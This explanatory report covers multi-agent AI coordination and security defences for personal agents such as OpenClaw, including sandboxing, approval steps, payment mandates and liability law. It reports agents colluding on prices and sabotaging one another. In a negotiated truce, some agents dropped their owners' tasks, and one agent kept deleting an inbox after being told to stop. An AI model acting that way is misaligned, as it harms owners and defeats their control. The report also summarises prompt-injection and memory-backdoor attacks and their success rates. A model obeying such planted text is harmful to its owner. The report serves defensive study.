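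Another test gave four agents different facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong choice, but each agent also had private information that pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups chose wrongly because agents either failed to share their private information or gave way to the apparent consensus.

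Agents agreed on prices much more easily. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, although nobody had told them to collude. Without the channel, they still matched prices to the penny through a public list. This is less clearly coordination, because the sellers had identical costs and could see one another's prices.

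The harm in such cases depends on what the agents should have been doing. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate as the shortfall between the group's result and the best it could have achieved. If full cooperation would earn a group 100 points, and two members pursue a private goal that reduces the total to 80, the shortfall is 20 points.

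Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions happened to conflict. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. They assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of 120 trials. Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled.

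A truce can also mean that agents give up what their owners asked for. In several Mythos 5 trials, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their original instructions. If the agents had belonged to three different owners, two of those owners might have been surprised to learn that their agents had agreed to drop the task.

### Why some groups organise and others don't

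Simon suggests that agents organise when they share a task with real consequences. Moltbook gave its agents a forum but no outside task that required them to cooperate, and their interaction was thin. OpenAI's agents had hard tasks and much to gain from one another's discoveries. Simon compares them to people in a disaster, who find other ways to communicate and divide the work when the telephone network fails.

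The impossible tasks that dominated OpenAI's message board support this explanation. So does the token craze on Moltbook, where even agents with money at stake could mint tokens on their own.

But Simon accepts that a pressing task is not enough by itself to make agents coordinate. Simon cites Silo-Bench, a test that divides information among agents so that they can solve each problem only by combining what they know. In more than 1,600 runs, the agents communicated actively but often failed to reach a correct joint answer. Results worsened as the tasks required more coordination, and no group of 50 or more agents succeeded on the hardest tasks.

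The kind of task may explain much of the difference. Suppose 50 agents are searching for a password and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding it. If they share what they find, the group has about a 39 per cent chance of success, and with 700 agents the chance rises above 99.9 per cent. Suppose instead that each of the 50 agents holds one piece of an answer and has a 95 per cent chance of passing it on correctly. All 50 pieces will arrive intact only about 8 per cent of the time, and adding more agents with more pieces makes failure more likely.

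Much of the Hugging Face attack resembled the search for a password, since one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. The same was true of Anthropic's hunt for security flaws. In Silo-Bench and the hiring decision, agents had to combine separate pieces of information, and most groups did badly. A group of agents could therefore be dangerous at finding a way into a computer system but still be poor at running a complicated joint project.

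The model also matters, since different models coordinated very differently on the same task in Anthropic's game test. OpenAI's research model was unusually persistent, had been trained to work with other agents and often had a large computing budget. Moltbook's agents used many models, belonged to many owners and often ran only briefly to check the site. Any of these differences might explain why OpenAI's agents organised and Moltbook's mostly didn't.

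Simon also cites Zerhoudi and colleagues' finding that agents' behaviour on Moltbook changed when the site changed its instructions, and suggests that the agents lacked a task worth coordinating around. But when the site's checklist made answering replies the top priority, agents took part in slightly fewer of the threads they had started.

Simon says that testing the idea would require groups under different amounts of task pressure. Researchers could give two groups the same model, computing budget and message board, but give only one of them a task that its members could not finish alone. If the group with that task organised and the other just chatted, the result would support Simon's explanation much more strongly than a comparison between Moltbook and a laboratory can.

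## Changes to settings, costs and liability that reduce harm

Andrew's agent might not have removed a stranger from the gym's waiting list if it had needed his approval first, or if the booking software had made one more check. A stronger gateway password would not have prevented the removal. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, divide the risks into planted instructions, mistakes that involve no attacker, malicious add-ons and weak deployment, and propose design changes for each. They did not measure how well those changes work, but other researchers have tested several.

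### Local access and isolation

The simplest remedy for exposed control panels is to make the gateway accept connections only from programs on its own machine. This is less convenient for the owner, who then needs a private network or a chat service to reach the agent from a phone. It does not protect against malicious emails, which arrive through the owner's own account.

Isolation limits the damage an agent can do after something goes wrong. A sandboxed agent can open only certain folders and contact only certain addresses, so a planted instruction to copy a password file fails if the file is outside the sandbox. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM researchers broke into two commercial agent systems in 2025. Both systems ran in containers, but the containers held sensitive material and let agents connect to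 outside servers. The paper recommends treating any code an agent runs as untrusted and blocking all outgoing connections except those the job needs.

In the largest test of such defences, Niu, Qu and colleagues ran 406 attacks on OpenClaw and two related platforms, using five models on each (*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, 2026). Attacks succeeded 53.5 per cent of the time on OpenClaw and 51.7 per cent on NemoClaw, which separates the gateway from the program that runs tools. That separation made little difference because nothing checked individual actions. On SeClaw, which has eight of the eleven defences the researchers looked for, 34.9 per cent of attacks succeeded.

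| Defence in SeClaw | Attacks it is meant to stop | Change from OpenClaw, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Checking skills' contents and refusing their bundled plug-ins | Malicious code in skills | −66 |
| Limiting what a skill may do | Malicious instructions in skills | −28 |
| Keeping tasks' contexts separate | Secrets leaking between tasks or agents | −14 |
| Checking output for secrets | Leaks through messages, tools and logs | −12 |
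| Checking whether each action is authorised | Instructions planted in documents | −9 |
| Screening incoming text with a model | Some of the same planted instructions | −6 |
| Auditing memory and restoring old versions | Instructions planted in memory | −1 |

The largest drop in attack success came mostly from removing a feature. A plug-in bundled with a skill runs as code inside the gateway and never reaches the model. Malicious plug-ins succeeded every time on the other two platforms. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which does not load bundled plug-ins, so its users lose the useful ones too.

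The benefit also depended on the model. With GPT-5.4, attackers' overall success rate fell from 69.7 per cent on OpenClaw to 21.9 per cent on SeClaw. With Claude Opus 4.6, it barely changed, from 21.9 to 20.9 per cent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, instructions planted in documents succeeded more often on SeClaw (71 per cent) than on OpenClaw (58 per cent). Niu and colleagues attribute this to required fields in SeClaw's structured tools, which the model filled with real passwords it had previously left out. Newer models would probably lower many of these rates, but they cannot stop a plug-in that is never part of their input.

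In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), defences interfered little with ordinary use. Agents under attack completed an average of 93 per cent of legitimate tasks without defences. With defences, they completed slightly fewer and took modestly longer. The completion rate would not reflect the disruption to an owner who relied on a plug-in that SeClaw refuses to load.

### Narrower and shorter access

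An agent that only needs to read a calendar for an hour can use a token that permits nothing else and expires after that hour. Someone who steals the token cannot use it to read mail, and cannot use it at all the next day. However, an overnight job may fail when its token expires. If the agent can renew the token itself, anyone who takes control of the agent can renew it too.

In the SeClaw comparison, the 28-point drop from limiting skills comes closest to measuring the effect of narrow permissions, though it concerns what a skill may do, not how long its access lasts. Detailed permissions are also hard to set correctly. Eykholt and colleagues note that OpenClaw has rules for the whole installation, each agent, each session and each tool, with complicated priorities between them. An owner can write a valid rule that allows more than they intended, and an automatic audit may not flag it because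 the rule contains no error.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) offers a skill that applies safer settings automatically. This spares owners the work, but they have to trust a downloaded skill with their security settings.

### Keeping strangers' text away from actions

OpenClaw advises having a separate agent read incoming mail. This works better if that agent can return only predetermined types of information. When a colleague asks to move a meeting, for example, the reading agent could return only a date and a time, and an ordinary program could check their format. A planted instruction to copy passwords would then not reach the main agent. The sender could still give a false time, and the main agent would not learn that the colleague had also asked the owner to bring a contract.

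Memory needs similar protection. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which models that strongly resisted one-off injections still accepted lasting backdoors in their workspace 95.5 per cent of the time. The defences did not track where text in sensitive files had come from. *ZoneClaw* (2026) tries to fix this by dividing memory into zones and keeping outsiders' text out of the files that carry the owner's authority. It gives each part of the agent its own context and list of permitted tools, without changing OpenClaw's code. The evaluation also counts how often an attacker's text reaches trusted memory.

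### Asking before irreversible steps

A safety researcher told her agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses the case to show that an instruction in a prompt does not guarantee that an agent will comply. An enforced approval step blocks the tool call until the owner answers, regardless of the model's output.

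In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) added an approval step for high-risk commands to OpenClaw and tested it on 47 attacks with six models. Depending on the model, OpenClaw stopped 17 to 83 per cent of attacks without the step and 19 to 92 per cent with it. The choice of model affected the results far more than the approval step did.

Approval also depends on people refusing the right actions. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The agent asked one group to approve every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

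| | Approve everything | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules did worst because people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The reviewing model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user every time, but users still approved 46 per cent of them.

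Some of those approvals were probably sensible. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. They still approved about 32 per cent of the other actions. Nobody in the simulation could lose real money, so people might be more careful with their own accounts, though they might also become less careful after answering 200 requests in a week.

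*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of incidents from real use and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 incidents. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, sometimes because users had turned off approval requests that could number in the hundreds per session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do, and some incidents involved both problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that users may keep approving actions because they are tired or facing a deadline, so a platform should not treat repeated approval as a sign of growing trust.

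Platforms can ask for approval less often by having the owner approve a whole plan, or by offering an "always allow" button. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that the button reduces fatigue by silently widening what the agent may do. Judging each action separately can also miss harmful combinations. An agent may be permitted to open a customer list and to send an email, but together these actions can leak the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval screens that link earlier actions to show their combined effect.

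Even a careful owner can miss an attack. In one of IBM's tests, attackers hid instructions in a bug report that looked ordinary to people, but the agent read the hidden text. The developers had assumed that anyone who gave the agent a report consented to everything it did next. Approval is more useful when owners are asked to approve only a few clearly described steps that they cannot undo. A message telling Andrew that his agent was about to cancel another member's place, perhaps permanently, would have been hard to misunderstand.

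### One unintended $500 purchase

The safest way to let an agent study someone's spending is to give it no way to make payments. IBTimes UK reports that Schwab plans connections through which agents can see balances but not move money. Schwab sets this limit through permissions on its own systems, so nothing an agent writes can override it. According to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, Google and Anthropic have introduced similar read-only tools. Read-only access still leaves the risk of disclosure, as in Shane Mac's case.

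An agent that shops needs more access than this. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a Google standard, can control that access through signed permissions called mandates. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) describes mandates as narrow and expiring, so that an agent can use one while its owner is away.

For example, an owner who wants a standing desk for a small room tells the agent that the desk must be no wider than 120 centimetres. The owner then signs an open mandate to spend up to $600 on a desk by Friday, but the mandate does not mention the width. The agent picks a $500 desk that is 160 centimetres wide.

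*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, describes the next steps. The shop signs the checkout details. The agent's side then produces two closed mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment. Each contains a hash, a short code computed from the shop's signed checkout that changes if anyone alters the details. The agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, a service that holds the owner's payment details. The provider checks the mandate and issues a payment token.

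All of these checks succeed, and the owner gets a desk that doesn't fit. If a thief tried to use the same payment mandate for a different checkout, the hash would not match and the payment would fail. If the owner had set a limit of $300, the $500 desk should also have failed the check. But nothing in the signed record shows that the agent ignored the width.

A shop could cause the same mistake by wrongly listing the desk as 120 centimetres wide. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) identifies this as a general limit of AP2, which verifies signatures but not the truth of the information behind them. Putting more conditions in the mandate would help, but an owner who has to specify every detail might save little effort by using an agent.

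The owner's bank can add its own limit, because AP2 does not change how banks and card networks process payments. With a limit of $300 a day, the bank would decline the $500 payment regardless of what the agent or shop had signed. A limit of $300 per purchase would be weaker, since an agent could buy two $250 items. Either limit would also block a $400 flight that the owner wanted.

### Costs that fall on attackers

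Rate limits, deposits and owner verification make abuse take more money or effort, but some also burden honest users. A good measure is a very small burden for a person with one account but a large one for a person with a thousand.

If Resy allowed 20 checks an hour, people looking for a dinner reservation would hardly notice, but the agent that checked hundreds of times an hour would have to slow down. Its owner could get around the limit by opening ten accounts, so rate limits work best when a site can tell which accounts belong to the same person. Moltbook cannot do that reliably with its verification through X, although bulk commenting there apparently fell after the site intervened. Stronger identity checks would make attacks more expensive, but they would also reduce honest users' privacy, and Moltbook has already leaked its users' email addresses once.

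A refundable deposit separates scammers from honest owners better than a fee does, because honest owners get it back. The scammer in the earlier example makes $0.001 per message after costs. If the site takes a $5 deposit and keeps it when it bans the account, the scammer has to send 5,000 messages per account to break even. If the site catches most scam accounts within 1,000 messages, the scam loses money. But if detection takes 10,000 messages, the scammer still makes $5 per account, so a deposit needs a rate limit or quick detection. It also fails when attackers hijack an honest person's account, because they lose that person's deposit instead of their own.

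The same reasoning applies to deposits on skill marketplaces. Antiy linked twelve accounts to at least 1,184 malicious skills. A $100 deposit per account would have cost $1,200 in total, while a $100 deposit per skill would have cost at least $118,400. But a hobbyist with 20 free skills would have to deposit $2,000 and might well give up. A marketplace could require deposits only from new publishers, or only for skills that run commands or use the network.

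ClawHub already scans skills, but scanning does little to deter attackers if they can rewrite a rejected skill and submit it again. Marketplaces would have a stronger reason to check publishers and delay risky skills if they had to compensate victims. However, few victims could prove which skill caused their loss, and a free registry might close rather than accept the risk.

### Who pays for an unintended payment

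Under US law, liability depends heavily on how the agent got access. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers, protects customers from unauthorised payments. But it excludes payments by a person to whom the customer gave an "access device", unless the customer has told the bank that this person's access has ended. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access, which seems to include a password.

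A customer who gives an agent a password is therefore in a weak position. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), disputes between customers and banks are largely settled in the bank's favour, unless the customer had revoked access or the bank had broken its own security procedures. A payment would not normally count as unauthorised just because the agent exceeded its instructions. So if the desk's buyer had given the agent a bank password, the owner would probably bear the $500 loss.

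If a thief tricks a customer into revealing their password, however, any payment the thief makes counts as unauthorised because the customer has not given them access, according to CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) says customers who report an unauthorised payment to the bank in time can lose up to $500 on a debit card and typically up to $50 on a credit card. Many card issuers promise more protection.

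Prompt injection falls between these cases, because the owner gave the agent access willingly and the criminal deceived only the agent. It is also unclear how the word "person" applies to an agent. If an agent is only a tool, the bank could argue that the customer made the payment, or gave access to the company running the agent. Chargeflow (2026), which sells services for payment disputes, notes that regulators have not yet applied the rules on authority to AI agents.

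Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a republished Goodwin article, explains that a credit card purchase can count as authorised even if the agent only appeared to have authority. But the buyer can also dispute goods that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. This might help if the shop had described a desk wrongly, though it would help less if the shop had sent exactly what the agent ordered.

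Banks are now making customers contractually responsible for transactions by their AI agents. Wells Fargo's terms of 24 November 2026 treat any transaction by a customer's agent as authorised, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. JPMorgan Chase has adopted a similar rule in a new agreement that starts on 1 January 2027 according to National Law Review, but on 27 October 2026 according to More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. TechRadar reports that Citibank's terms hold the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent.

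Shops and card networks are also making customers responsible for what their agents do. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Target treats purchases by agents as authorised by the customer. Chargeflow says that Visa's October rules make the cardholder responsible for the agent provider's actions without adding a new way to dispute them. These terms do not automatically override federal consumer protections, so a customer whose agent was hijacked may still have a valid claim.

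The Consumer Bankers Association, a bank trade group, warns that new payment systems for agents might protect customers less than cards do, but it has not called for immediate regulation. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that the CFPB should state clearly that customers who use an agent keep their right to dispute errors. The CFPB is also reconsidering its 2024 open banking rule, which would require banks to share account data with approved third parties through a dedicated connection. The review covers who may act as a customer's representative. A federal court has blocked enforcement of the rule.

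### Agents on sites that forbid them

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 because Perplexity's Comet browser shopped on Amazon for its users after Amazon told the company to stop. A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform*, the judge relied on a 2016 ruling that Facebook could withdraw another company's access even though users had shared their passwords.

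On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order against Perplexity. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the decision depended on how Comet worked. The user's computer contacted Amazon, while Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back directions. The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, and called the agent "a tool, not a person". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

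An OpenClaw agent on its owner's laptop resembles Comet in this respect. A hosted agent that logs in from its company's servers might not, and the court did not decide that question. The ruling concerned only computer-access laws. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) notes that shops can still sue over broken terms of service or block agents by technical means.

### Government action

China restricted OpenClaw in state bodies and banks in March 2026. Zheng and colleagues note that China's national computer emergency team has also warned of serious risks from the program. A restriction like this keeps agents away from sensitive systems without relying on anyone to configure the agents correctly. But it also blocks safe uses and does not protect employees' home computers.

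Other governments have mostly given advice. In 2026, Australia's ASD and agencies from several other countries issued joint guidance that treats autonomous agent software as a critical route for attacks. Companies are writing most of the technical rules for payments and identification. Google has AP2, and Meta is developing Poppy, a protocol that would notify a business when an agent is acting for a customer. A bank or shop could then treat the agent differently from its owner, if the agent identified itself honestly.

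As of November 2026, no law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom was written specifically for purchases by agents, according to Chargeflow. Chargeflow reports that the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, dated 11 November, would let consumers set how freely an agent may buy things, with fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's turnover. Companies would then be legally required to offer a spending control that is now optional.

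### Whether platforms should be liable

Goodwin thinks the real legal risk lies in disputes between customers and the platforms that pay on their behalf, because the law there is much less settled than it is between customers and banks. The main argument for making platforms liable is that they are often best placed to prevent the harm. A company that runs a hosted agent can add an approval step for every customer at once, while each customer would have to discover the danger separately. Eykholt and colleagues complain that developers leave security to users who cannot fully assess the risks.

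Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* describes a precedent in payments, where US law deliberately made banks responsible for unauthorised use of the electronic access devices they issued. Liability can also correct incentives. In the earlier example, an owner gained $15 a month by turning off approvals that saved other people $40. If the owner had to pay that $40, they would lose $25 a month overall by turning approvals off. A platform that had to pay would have a reason to make approvals less tiresome, so that fewer owners turned them off.

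The argument against broad liability is strongest for OpenClaw. The foundation behind it gives the program away, and owners choose the model, the permissions and the skills. Making the foundation pay for every loss could end the project without making the owners' machines safer. Large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones, so broad liability might also reduce competition. And owners who knew someone else would pay might take less care.

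Model developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, but they do not decide whether an owner lets it delete files. A shop or gym, however, controls its own software and can add a missing check.

These differences are a reason to divide the loss according to who controlled the step that failed. When Annica Benning's agent bought a bikini she says she never approved, the hosted platform controlled both the approval step and the payment, so it would be reasonable for the platform to pay. If an OpenClaw owner turns off approvals and the agent then cancels a stranger's booking, the owner has a much weaker case for passing on the cost. Courts would need a reliable record of the settings at the time and who had changed them.
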